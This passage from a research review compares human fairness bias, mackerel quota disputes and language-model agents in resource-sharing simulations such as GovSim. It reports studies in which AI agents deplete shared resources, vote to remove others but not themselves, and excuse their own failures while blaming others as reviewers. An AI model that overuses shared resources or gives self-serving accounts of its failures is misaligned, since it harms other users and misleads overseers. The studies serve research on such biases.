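Plain greed would produce nearly the same averages, so we cannot tell from the averages alone which of the two explanations is right. Suppose one member in five takes as much as possible and the rest each take an equal share of 12.5%. Advantaged members would then average 16.7% and disadvantaged members 13.3%, and the group would take 60%.

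The ratings help only a little because they covered the decision process, the participant's income and other members' greed, but not the share that each member deserved. Participants answered six questions about satisfaction and fairness after each system. Nockur and colleagues found that the answers were correlated and combined them into one score from 1 to 7.

When members decided alone, advantaged members scored the system about 0.6 points higher than disadvantaged members did, as one would expect if people approve of arrangements that favour them. But they scored the median system another 0.6 points higher, although it cut their take by about four percentage points and gave everyone the same amount. This preference may not be evidence against the bias, because the median system did not reduce their earnings over the five rounds. A healthier pool made up for their smaller percentage.

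The voting system produced something closer to fair-share claims, because each member had to propose an amount for all four. In unequal groups, the failed proposals averaged 12.5% per member, exactly the sustainable rate. They differed from the successful ones mainly in giving some members, usually the advantaged ones, much more than others. These groups evidently found it easier to recognise how much they could take together than to agree on how to divide it. But a proposal made to win votes is not a private judgment of fairness, and these averages do not show who made the lopsided proposals.

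Members took 11.9% each after a successful vote and 15.4% after a failed one. Nockur and colleagues note that part of this difference may arise because cooperative groups are more likely to agree. Votes failed more often in unequal groups, but when a vote succeeded, advantaged and disadvantaged members took about the same.

### Northeast Atlantic mackerel

Governments that share a real fishery publish their quotas, so anyone can add up what they claim. Northeast Atlantic mackerel is a good case because the fish cross the waters of the European Union, the Faroe Islands, Greenland, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom. Russia also catches them, mostly in international waters. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises each year on the total catch.

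ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) shows that the parties' declared quotas together exceeded that advice in every year from 2010 to 2025. In 2025, the quotas totalled 760,714 tonnes, or 132% of the advised 576,958 tonnes. Over the previous nine years, this percentage ranged from 112% in 2019 to 181% in 2018. Catches since 2010 have exceeded the advice by 39% on average.

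For 2026, ICES cut its advised catch to 174,357 tonnes because it estimated that the spawning stock had fallen below the level that has historically produced good numbers of young fish. In December 2025, four of the parties agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes. Their 2026 quotas below are calculated from the percentages in the UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025). Russia's comes from The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026), which cites the European Commission.

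| Party | Landings in 2024 (tonnes) | Percentage of 2024 advice | Quota for 2026 (tonnes) | Percentage of 2026 advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 225,562 | 30.5% | 91,348 | 52.4% |
| Norway | 250,186 | 33.8% | 78,939 | 45.3% |
| Russia | 84,526 | 11.4% | 67,548 | 38.7% |
| Faroe Islands | 72,163 | 9.8% | 35,881 | 20.6% |
| Iceland | 89,614 | 12.1% | 31,396 | 18.0% |
| European Union | 157,895 | 21.4% | outside the agreement | |
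| Greenland | 14,789 | 2.0% | outside the agreement | |
| Total | 894,735 | 121.0% | 305,111 without EU and Greenland | 175.0% |

The 2026 quotas exceed ICES's advice for two reasons. First, the four parties based their shares on a total 71% higher than ICES advised. Second, the claimed shares add up to more than that total. The four assigned themselves 79.5% of it, and Russia's quota equals another 22.6%, which already exceeds 100% without the EU and Greenland. If those two claimed the same fraction of the catch as they landed in 2024, about 19%, the claims would come to 121%. On these figures, the conflict over shares adds about a fifth, and the higher total adds considerably more.

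The four governments chose the higher, more convenient of two totals that scientists had calculated. PelAC (2026), an advisory council on fisheries for mackerel and similar species, explains that ICES's figure fell from 299,010 to 174,357 tonnes when its drafting group based the forecast on the numbers of young fish since 2017 instead of since 2014. ICES put the chance that the stock would be below the danger level in 2027 at 57% with the higher catch, 50% with the lower one and 39% even with no fishing.

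A stock can grow even when the catch exceeds the advice. The advice for 2026 was meant to rebuild a depleted stock, and ICES forecast slight growth even with a catch of 604,000 tonnes. According to that forecast, the 2026 quotas would slow the recovery. Over the longer term, however, catches above the advice coincided with the stock's decline to below the danger level.

The parties can appeal to different standards for dividing the fish. The four-party record uses evidence of where the mackerel live as a basis for shares, but it does not set a separate criterion for each country. Shares could also be based on past catches, but the result would depend heavily on the year chosen. Iceland took less than 1% of the catch in 2006, 17% in 2012 and 10% in 2024. Under the agreement, it receives 12.5% before transfers between the parties and 10.5% after them.

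People could sincerely disagree about whether Russia's quota is excessive, depending on the baseline they use. The Commission described it as nearly five times Russia's 2004 quota, but it is also a fifth less than Russia's 2024 catch.

The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in international waters, has since capped Russian mackerel catches there at 1,495 tonnes from August 2026. The EU, the UK and Iceland also applied the restrictions in their own waters and barred ships carrying larger amounts of Russian mackerel from their ports, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

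The mackerel stock looked healthier by the autumn. Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, reports that ICES estimated it at 3.2 million tonnes and advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, twice the advice for 2026. The stock was therefore above the danger level of about 3.07 million tonnes set in 2025, but well below the 4.12 million at which ICES would stop reducing fishing to help it recover. The chair of a Scottish industry group argued that the improvement vindicated the higher total for 2026. But extra fishing cannot have enlarged the stock, so either the fish did better than ICES expected or the estimate changed.

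NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11% cut. Both descriptions can be right if the cut is measured from what fleets were expected to catch in 2026, which would have been about 397,000 tonnes, or 2.3 times the catch advised for that year.

The four-party arrangement runs through 2028, but the six coastal parties have not yet all agreed on how to divide the catch. Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, notes that their combined catches are still generally well above the advised level.

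### Fair shares and bargaining positions

The mackerel quotas fit the pattern that egocentric fairness predicts, but they cannot show that any government believes its own share is fair. A government that privately thinks 20% would be fair has good reason to demand 25%, because it expects to give something up later. Its ministers also answer to domestic fishing ports, not foreign ones.

If negotiators expect future shares to depend partly on past catches, a large quota not only brings in fish now but also strengthens a country's case for a larger share later. A government could then overfish for purely strategic reasons while describing its quota as fair. The final percentages also reflect trades between the four parties, which raised the British share from 25.4% to 30.6%, so that figure is not simply what Britain or anyone else considered fair.

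Private answers from negotiators would be more informative. Kriss and colleagues cite a 2010 survey by Lange and others, in which people involved in international climate policy tended to prefer the fairness criteria that suited their own side's material interests. They were also more likely to think that self-interest had influenced other parties' choice of criteria than their own. Negotiators who knowingly used fairness as a tactic might give a researcher the same answers, but people who had come to believe their own case would also give them.

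## Language-model agents sharing a resource as equals, 2024 to 2026

Language-model agents write out some reasoning before they choose a catch, whereas fisheries ministers seldom explain their private reasons for a quota. The written reasoning may not be what produced the choice, but it gives researchers more to examine than a quota alone. Researchers can also rerun the same season with one thing changed.

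*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), the best-known simulation of this kind. Its agents all have the same role, so it resembles the equal groups of 1996 more than the unequal ones.

### How GovSim works

Five agents, all running on the same model, fish a lake that can hold 100 tons and starts full. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and all the catches take effect at once. If the agents want more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish a ton at a time to randomly chosen agents until the lake is empty. A moderator playing the mayor then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. Each agent notes anything from the conversation that it should remember when planning.

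The remaining fish double at the end of each month, up to the limit of 100 tons. The run lasts twelve months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, which counts as collapse. Every agent knows the growth rule and is told to earn as much as it can in the long term, with each ton of fish worth $1,000. Piatti and colleagues tried to word the instructions to encourage neither cooperation nor greed.

If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents take *x*, the stock next month is 2(*h* − *x*), up to the limit. The sustainable total is therefore half the stock, which for a full lake is 50 tons a month, or ten tons per agent. The agents have identical rights to fish, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out in introducing a simulation with unequal roles, so all three division rules give each agent ten tons.

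Piatti and colleagues also wrote two versions with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds send sheep to a shared pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a shared river.

### The results from 2024

The table gives the survival rate, the fraction of runs in which the resource lasted to the final month. Each model had five runs per version, so a single run changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

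| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Every other model failed in every run, and most emptied the lake in the first month. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o always preserved the lake, but GPT-4-turbo's agents caught 109 tons each over the year, out of a possible 120, while GPT-4o's caught 71.

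Curvo and Dragomir (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated key parts of the study and also found that large models such as GPT-4-turbo could sustain the resource, while smaller ones failed without help. In mixed groups, stronger models could lead weaker ones to behave more like them.

### Why a collapsed lake is not evidence of biased fairness

When the lake is full, the obvious fair share is ten tons per agent, and an agent that wants more cannot justify it by a larger fleet, a longer history or a greater need. This does not rule out biased fairness, because the equal groups in the 1996 study also lacked such arguments but still claimed 114% of the fish before they talked. How the GovSim agents overfished is better evidence of whether they had this bias.

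In the runs that collapsed in the first month, agents caught an average of 20 tons each, so the five together took all 100 tons, twice the sustainable total. With Llama-2-70B, every agent got exactly 20 tons in every run. An agent that takes a fifth of the fish is not favouring itself over the other four, and if all five called that share fair, group egocentrism would be exactly 1. The overuse would then come from dividing all the fish equally, instead of only the half that they could safely take. Other models shared the fish much less evenly, so equal division cannot explain every collapse.

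The differences between versions are also evidence against egocentric fairness as the cause of overuse. GPT-4-turbo's agents preserved the lake in every run and the pasture in none, although the arithmetic and the equal shares were the same. It is hard to see why a bias in one's own favour would affect shepherds but not fishers. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier to understand because it involves only fish, whereas the pasture involves both sheep and grass.

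A separate test of the models' reasoning used 150 problems for each of four skills: predicting how the stock would change, choosing a sustainable catch on their own, calculating the sustainable limit when told that everyone would take the same amount, and calculating it without being told this. Models that scored higher also made the resource last longer, and scores on each test accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in survival time. Even the best model chose a sustainable catch no more than 30% of the time when it decided alone.

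Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their catches on the group. The correlations alone would not establish this, because a model that is better at arithmetic is usually better at negotiating too. In a further experiment that supports the conclusion more directly, they added a warning to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, apparently ten tons each when the lake was full. Claude-3 Haiku's agents had emptied the lake in the first month of every run, but with the warning they preserved it for all twelve months every time. Across models and versions, the resource lasted about four months longer with the warning.

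The sentence contains no argument about who deserves what, so its success fits an explanation based on reasoning. But it also gives all five agents the same number, which could help either by correcting an arithmetic mistake or by settling a disagreement about shares.

Agents that could talk mostly agreed on limits at or below the sustainable one, while those that could not overused the resource by about 22%. In the conversations, an agent that had caught more than the others usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share. This suggests that it did not judge its catch fair, since it would then have had a reason to defend it, as some students defended theirs in the 1996 debriefing.

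Plain greed can also damage the lake. In one experiment, a newcomer instructed to make money and not to care whether the fish ran out joined four established GPT-4o agents. Across the three versions of the experiment, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the catches became much less equal. The newcomer's instructions did not suggest that its larger catch was fair.

### What biased claims would do in this lake

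Piatti and colleagues did not ask their agents what share would be fair, so nobody can calculate group egocentrism from their results. GovSim's rules are enough, however, to work out how biased claims would affect the lake.

The calculation is only an illustration. Suppose the agents know they can safely take half of the current stock of *h* tons, but their claims always add up to *q* times that amount. They take *qh*/2 tons and leave *h* − *qh*/2, which doubles to (2 − *q*)*h*. The table sets *q* to the scores of the unequal groups in 1996, which were 1.23 before discussion and 1.11 after it.

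| Claims as a multiple of the sustainable total | First month's catch per agent (tons) | Stock after twelve months (tons) | Year's catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 100 | 120 |
| 1.11 | 11.1 | 25 | 76 |
| 1.23 | 12.3 | 4 | 51 |

At 1.23, the stock shrinks by 23% a month, leaving less than 5 tons after twelve months. At 1.11, it shrinks by 11% a month, leaving about 25 tons after the same period. In both cases the agents end up with far less fish than if they had each accepted ten tons a month.

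These groups adjust their claims as the stock falls. If they instead kept taking the first month's amount, five agents catching 12.3 tons each would empty the lake in the third month, and five catching 11.1 tons each would do so in the fourth. A modest bias would then destroy the fishery almost as fast as dividing up the whole lake would.

GovSim's standard measures could easily miss the slower decline. With claims at 1.23, the lake still holds 5.6 tons at the start of the twelfth month, so the run could count as a success by the published definition. Catch size is also unreliable. GPT-4o's agents caught only 71 tons each because they were too cautious, while agents with claims at 1.11 would catch 76 tons each but lose three-quarters of the stock.

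A separate measure, over-usage, is the percentage of catches that exceed the sustainable limit. The published formula uses the limit for the whole group, so when the lake is full, an agent's catch counts only if it exceeds 50 tons, and a catch of 12.3 tons would not count. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, interprets the measure this way and found that over-usage never exceeded 1.08% in tests of newer models.

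The figures from 2024 cannot have come from that formula if it counts actual catches. Two agents cannot both take more than half of the lake, so at most one catch in five could exceed the limit each month. Yet Piatti and colleagues report over-usage of 60% for Llama-2-70B in the fishery. They may have counted what agents asked for, or compared each catch with one agent's share of the sustainable total.

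*Kant-Q* (2026), a study of simple learning algorithms that do not use language, counts a catch as over-usage if it exceeds one agent's share. Every 12.3-ton catch in the illustration would then count, so over-usage would be 100% instead of zero. But catches of 11 and 50 tons would count equally, and the measure would still not show whether anyone thought them fair. Over-usage in this sense also does not always threaten the lake. One group of algorithms in *Kant-Q* exceeded their individual shares in 16% of catches, but the lake lasted all twelve months because others took less.

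### Newer models in the same lake

In Rehm's version of GovSim, each agent must have seven tons a month, from its catch or its savings, or it permanently leaves the game. In the standard setting, the lake can supply 50 tons a month, enough to cover the 35 that the five agents need. The table shows how eight models did in five runs each.

| Model | Runs in which the lake lasted twelve months | Average months completed | Months in which the group caught over 50 tons |
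|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 12.0 | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 12.0 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 12.0 | 5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 11.8 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 10.0 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 11.0 | 21% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 8.4 | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2.6 | 100% |

Most of these models did much better than most 2024 models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still overfished every month. Several are small, inexpensive versions, so their failures are weak evidence of what the strongest models would do.

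GPT-5.4 Mini's agents caught 70% of what the lake could have supplied, in equal amounts, which is the result when everyone takes exactly seven tons. They seem to have taken what they needed instead of the ten tons an equal division allowed. Mistral Large 3's agents fished too little. Their lake always survived, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents did, because the others did not get enough fish.

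The last column understates overfishing once a lake has shrunk. If 60 tons remain and the agents take 40, the stock falls to 40 tons the next month, but Rehm's measure does not count the catch as overfishing because it is below 50 tons.

Rehm also let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. They most often proposed catch limits. With this lawmaking, the lake lasted in 80% of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs, up from none. Across all eight models, the share of runs that lasted twelve months with nobody starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

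Laws helped much less when Rehm reduced the lake's capacity to 56 tons. The sustainable total was then 28 tons, so everyone would eventually starve on an equal share of 5.6 tons. Agents often proposed removing members from the group, and their votes depended on who would be removed. Qwen 3.5 122B's agents voted for removal laws they had proposed 85% of the time when the preview showed that somebody else would be removed, but 3% when it showed that they would be.

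In a controlled vote on a single law to remove an agent from the game, agents were about 11 points less likely to approve the removal if the ballot named them than if it named another agent. The gap disappeared when the removal would happen later and the ballot did not say whom it would affect. This resembles the climate experiment by Kriss and colleagues, in which Americans and Chinese students disagreed much more once they knew their own countries would pay. But Rehm's agents were voting on whether they would stay in the game, not on what was fair, so ordinary self-interest could explain the gap.

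Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed the discussions from GovSim and ran 50 games of each version (fishery, pasture and river) with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With a standard reasoning prompt, the fishery lasted 46.5% of the twelve months on average, the pasture 21% and the river 12%. When the researchers told the agents to work out from the situation what they had to share and how to divide it, these averages rose to 99%, 72% and 85%, respectively.

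When Yuan and colleagues removed the part of the prompt about whether the agents' claims overlapped, the average for the three versions fell from 85% to 58%. They report that the agents then divided the lake's full capacity instead of the amount it could sustain. Llama-2-70B's equal catches of 20 tons two years earlier are consistent with the same mistake.

Three other prompts told the agents to predict what the others would do. Yuan and colleagues argue that expecting others to harvest gives an agent a reason to harvest first, much as considering others' views increased catches in the cod experiment. Their fishery results only partly support this. One prompt reduced the lake's average survival to 29%, but the other two raised it to 63% and 81%. Predicting others' harvests may help an agent recognize that the lake is in danger, as well as lead it to harvest first.

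*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to describe how otherwise identical agents regarded each other. The study used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and LLaMA-3.3-70B. Groups of three generally managed the lake better when the prompt described trust between them than when it described distrust. The same was true for liking each other and for being open to each other's proposals. Ten of the twelve comparisons showed a clear benefit.

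This is evidence that distrust can cause overuse among equals, but not that distrust explains the usual collapses. Statements of trust did not consistently improve results over a prompt without any description of relationships, and GPT-4.1 performed about as well without them.

Self-interest can also spread through a group of equals without any disagreement about fairness. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with either selfish or collective aims for a resource game. Each round, players chose either a restrained harvest or one twice as large. If everyone chose the larger harvest, the resource was gone after one round. The researchers then simulated users who tended to copy whichever kind of strategy had earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies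 took over and total earnings were low.

### A shared energy reserve

In each run of *Draining the Energy Commons*, four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 played households that both produced and used electricity. The agents could not talk, and they saw no record of what the others had taken. Each round, a household had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, which left it 2.75 kWh short and the four together 11 kWh short.

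The agents could store their surplus, add it to a shared reserve, cut some of their demand or request energy from the reserve. The ordinary grid covered any remaining shortfall. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and refilled according to the same formula as the fish stock in the first section. It started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run and a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily could reduce future capacity for everyone. Runs lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know this.

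In the main comparison, the researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled. The reserve stayed at or very near a healthy level when it could replace at least the 11 kWh that the households lacked. When it could replace at most 10 kWh, all three models ran it down, and at 9.17 kWh or less they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs.

Under this greater scarcity, requests in the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum the reserve could replace. The figure was 1.04 for GPT-5.4-mini, 1.11 for Grok-4.3 and 1.48 for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The overall average is close to the 1996 egocentrism score of 1.23, but it compares requests with physical replenishment and involves no judgments of fairness.

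A simpler explanation for 1.21 is that the agents asked, on average, for roughly what they needed. The households were short by 11 kWh and the reserve could replace 9.17 kWh, a ratio of 1.20. Gemini's higher figure may include energy that its agents had put into the reserve during the day and tried to reclaim at night.

No agent had to claim more than its neighbours for this to happen. An equal share of the maximum refill was 2.29 kWh and each household was short by 2.75 kWh, so the reserve could have lasted if every household had managed with about 0.46 kWh less. Because they did not, more than 93% of the energy they had to take from the grid fell in the second half of the run.

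The researchers calculated how purely self-interested households would use the reserve, depending on how much they cared about the future. Households that valued each round at 95% of the one before would preserve the reserve, so self-interest alone does not explain the result. Households that valued each round at only 90% of the one before would run the reserve down about as far as the models did. The agents therefore behaved like impatient, self-interested users, but the researchers caution that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refilled and a failure to coordinate could all produce this pattern.

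More reasoning helped only one of the three models. The researchers measured how far the reserve fell below its most productive level, as a fraction of that level averaged over the run. Greater reasoning effort reduced this shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite but did not reliably change it for the other two.

Identical agents can overuse a reserve by about a fifth without any dispute over shares, so a similar excess among unequal agents would not show that they had a biased sense of fairness. Researchers would need to compare them with a matching group of equals, as in 1996, to measure how much overuse the inequality added.

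## Whether language models judge fairness in their own favour, 2025 to 2026

To test whether a language model has a biased sense of fairness, researchers need to ask it what is fair when it stands to gain, and again about the same case when it does not. The closest studies do this with small sets of goods or with blame for failed work, rather than with fish.

### Dividing goods as an outsider and as a recipient

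In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) for the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently. Each model answered every problem 100 times. The problems came from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe, which supplied human answers for comparison. In one problem, three people shared four goods, and the model could leave a good unassigned. The table shows how many points each good was worth to each person.

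| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

The model divided the goods as an outsider in the original version, and as person 2 or person 3 in two others. An impartial judge would divide them the same way in all three.

GPT-4o's answers to this problem changed in the way egocentric fairness predicts. As an outsider, it most often gave good 2 to person 1, good 3 to person 2, and the other two goods to person 3, for payoffs of 47, 48 and 43. That division is envy-free, meaning nobody would prefer another person's goods to their own. When GPT-4o was person 2, its most common answer was the same. But when it was person 3, it most often took goods 3 and 4 for itself, which raised its payoff to 52 and cut person 2's to 45.

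Person 2 would envy person 3 under the new division, but the worst-off person would get 45 points instead of 43, so a reasonable principle supports this division too. In each role, GPT-4o's most common answer followed whichever of the two principles gave it more points, and it kept good 3 both times. However, these answers made up only 20% of its responses as person 2 and 38% as person 3.

A second problem, also with three people and four goods, gave almost the opposite result. The table below shows how much the person named in the first column would receive under each model's most common answer. The first figure is for when the model was an outsider, and the second is for when it was that person.

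| Problem and role | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, person 2 | 48 → 48 | 48 → 48 | 93 → 48 | 93 → 93 |
| First problem, person 3 | 43 → 52 | 43 → 23 | 20 → 25 | 20 → 20 |
| Second problem, person 2 | 60 → 20 | 60 → 40 | 40 → 40 | 20 → 20 |
| Second problem, person 3 | 52 → 54 | 52 → 54 | 52 → 97 | 97 → 97 |

The person received the same good in both versions, but its value differed slightly between them, so the rises from 52 to 54 are not real gains. The model favoured itself in three of the sixteen comparisons, took less in four, and showed no real change in nine.

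Hosseini and Khanna interpret some of the lower payoffs as self-sacrifice, but in three of the four cases nobody else gained. As person 3 in the first problem, for example, Claude kept only good 1 and left out good 4, which was worth 20 points to it and almost nothing to the others. Claude often gave each person one good and discarded the rest, so its lower payoffs may reflect a crude method of division rather than generosity. Only GPT-4o's drop from 60 to 20 helped someone else, raising person 3's payoff from 52 to 97.

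The clearest gain was in the second problem, where Gemini's payoff rose from 52 to 97. Even that gain is uncertain, because the outsider and participant versions of the problem listed the people and goods in different orders, and order alone can change a model's answer. When Hosseini and Khanna reordered the people in the first problem, Claude gave its usual answer 73 percentage points less often. The first problem is a cleaner test of roles, and the gains there were only nine points for GPT-4o and five for Gemini.

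People's answers to the second problem hardly depended on their role. As outsiders, 28.1% chose the division that gave person 2 the payoff of 60, compared with 34.1% when they were person 2, and the difference was not statistically significant. People do show a bias in their own favour in other settings, including the 1996 fishery, so this task may not be very good at revealing it.

### Strict standards and self-favouring standards

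*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models but asked them only about their own shares. In the main version, the model was one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure. It was told what each item was worth to it and which items it had received. It was then asked either whether its share was acceptable or whether it would like to swap with another pirate. The researchers gave each model the same sequences of ten questions that 150 people had answered, which produced about 1,500 answers per model.

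The seven models in the main comparison were Phi-4-14B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Han and colleagues counted a share as judged fair if the respondent called it acceptable or declined to swap it. The table gives results for three of the models.

| What the respondent's share offered | People | DeepSeek-70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6-Terra |
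|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other pirate's share was worth more to the respondent | 81% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| At least a quarter of the treasure's total value | 66% | 58% | 48% | 47% |
| Less than a quarter, but at least the "maximin share" | 46% | 42% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Another share was worth more, but not after losing one item | 39% | 34% | 5% | 4% |

The maximin share is the most someone could guarantee themselves by sorting the treasure into four piles and receiving the worst one. If the items cannot be split, this share can be worth less than a quarter of the total. People accepted such shares about half the time. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did, while DeepSeek-70B accepted them about as often as people did.

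Someone can think their share is fair and still want a better one, so counting a wish to swap as a judgment of unfairness could make respondents look stricter than they are. But the two questions gave similar results for the strictest models. GPT-5.6-Terra called its share acceptable 30% of the time and declined to swap 26% of the time. The gap was much larger for people, who called their share acceptable 73% of the time and declined to swap 31% of the time.

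A fairness standard is egocentric if it requires a larger share for oneself than for others. Suppose a model rejects a 23% share of the treasure. It is egocentric if it thinks 23% is enough for another pirate, but strict and unbiased if it would call 23% unfair to any pirate. A person who accepts 20% for themselves but thinks 10% is enough for others demands less than the strict model but is more biased.

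Strictness about fairness would not by itself make users claim more of a shared resource than there is. If all users can sell fish at the same price, they value a ton of it equally. A division of the catch is then envy-free only when everyone gets the same amount, and these equal shares add up to no more than the catch.

The unequal fleets described earlier can be used to test whether an agent keeps its standard of fairness when that standard would give it less. An agent that demands equal shares when it represents a small fleet should also accept them when it represents the largest, even though it would get only 667 tons. If it switches to equal cuts and claims 1,333 tons, it is favouring itself.

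Han and colleagues did not ask their models to judge the same share when someone else held it, and they leave judgments by impartial observers to future research. Their results therefore show that most of these models are stricter than people about their own shares, but not that they are more egocentric. A strict negotiating agent might reject a share that the person it represents would gladly have accepted.

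### Swaps that help someone else

In one version of the pirate task, respondents also knew how the other pirates valued the shares, so they could see who would gain from a swap.

| Who would gain from the swap | People made the swap | GPT-5.6-Terra made the swap | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the respondent | 72% | 99% | 35% to 99% |
| Both pirates | 48% | 85% | 80% to 85% |
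| Only the other pirate, at the respondent's cost | 17% | 0% | 0% to 2% |

Six of the seven models never made a swap that helped another pirate at a loss to themselves. The exception, Gemma 3 27B, did so 2.4% of the time. The percentages imply that people made seven such swaps in 41 opportunities and Gemma made one, so the difference comes from only a few decisions. Some of the people who made them may have misread the values rather than acted out of kindness.

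The models were not uniformly selfish. DeepSeek-R1 made only 35% of the swaps that benefited only itself, about half the rate for people. None of these choices is a judgment about fairness, because respondents were asked which share they would like to have.

The wording of the question also affected whether the models reasoned about their own payoff or about fairness before answering. Han and colleagues used another language model to classify the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4-14B. When the question was about swapping, the reasoning dealt mainly with the model's own payoff in 65% to 97% of cases, except where the share was envy-free. When the question was whether the share was acceptable and the model was shown only its own items, it applied a fairness standard in 75% to 100% of cases, checking whether it had a quarter of the total value.

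### Blame as the agent and as the reviewer

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's judgments of the same case in two roles, though these were about blame instead of shares. The study used 200 records of failed tasks in which the cause was deliberately unclear. In half of them a human had given the instructions, and in the other half another AI agent had planned the work. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. Both times it had to blame either the agent that had failed or something beyond that agent's control.

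A model that answers inconsistently will sometimes change its verdict between roles without being biased, but these random changes should go in both directions about equally often. The table therefore shows the number of cases in which a model excused only itself minus the number in which it blamed only itself.

| Model | Human gave the instructions | Another agent planned the work |
|---|---|---|
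| GPT-5.1 | 5% − 1% = 4% | 23% − 3% = 20% |
| GPT-5 | 22% − 1% = 21% | 23% − 10% = 13% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% − 1% = 16% | 23% − 5% = 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% − 2% = 11% | 31% − 8% = 23% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% − 3% = 15% | 25% − 4% = 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% − 4% = 25% | 29% − 3% = 26% |

All twelve differences favour the model's own role, which is a much more consistent pattern than in the division of goods. GPT-5.1 showed little bias when a human was involved because it blamed the agent 94% of the time in both roles. It was much more inclined to excuse itself when the other party was also an agent. Tests that pair models with human users could therefore miss a bias that appears when agents deal with each other, as they do in most simulated fisheries.

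The reviewer's job may explain part of the difference. Reviewers are supposed to find faults, so a model may blame the agent more in that role even if it has no tendency to protect itself. A reader who wasn't told to audit the work would be a better comparison.

Li and colleagues also trained a small model to state its initial view, test it against the evidence and then reconcile the two. On questions about financial documents, the model excused itself when it was the agent but blamed the agent when it was the reviewer in 5.4% of cases. Three larger models without this training did so in 13.5% to 24.8% of cases. The researchers knew the true cause of each failure in those questions, so they could reward the model for identifying it. The same training would be harder to apply to a dispute over fishing rights, which has no known correct answer.

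### Credit and blame in pairs

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied how agents share responsibility for something they have done together. They created 800 agents from one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gave them cautious, neutral or risk-seeking personas, and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task.

Each member of a pair chose one of nine places to look for food. Places further out offered larger rewards but a higher risk of predator attack. The pair went to the midpoint of the two choices and split the gain or loss equally. Each member then said how much of the result was its own doing, on a scale from 0 (entirely the partner's) to 1 (entirely its own).

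On average, agents claimed a share of the credit for gains that was 3.1 percentage points higher than their share of the blame for losses. For people, the difference was 8.1 points. In a pair with the average bias, the two members' combined claims to credit therefore exceed their combined claims to blame by about 6 points if they are agents and about 16 points if they are people.

The agents' smaller bias may partly reflect how they used the scale. They chose the exact midpoint 74% of the time and never claimed full responsibility. The bias also came from different members of the pair:

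| Member of the pair | People: credit claimed | People: blame accepted | Agents: credit claimed | Agents: blame accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
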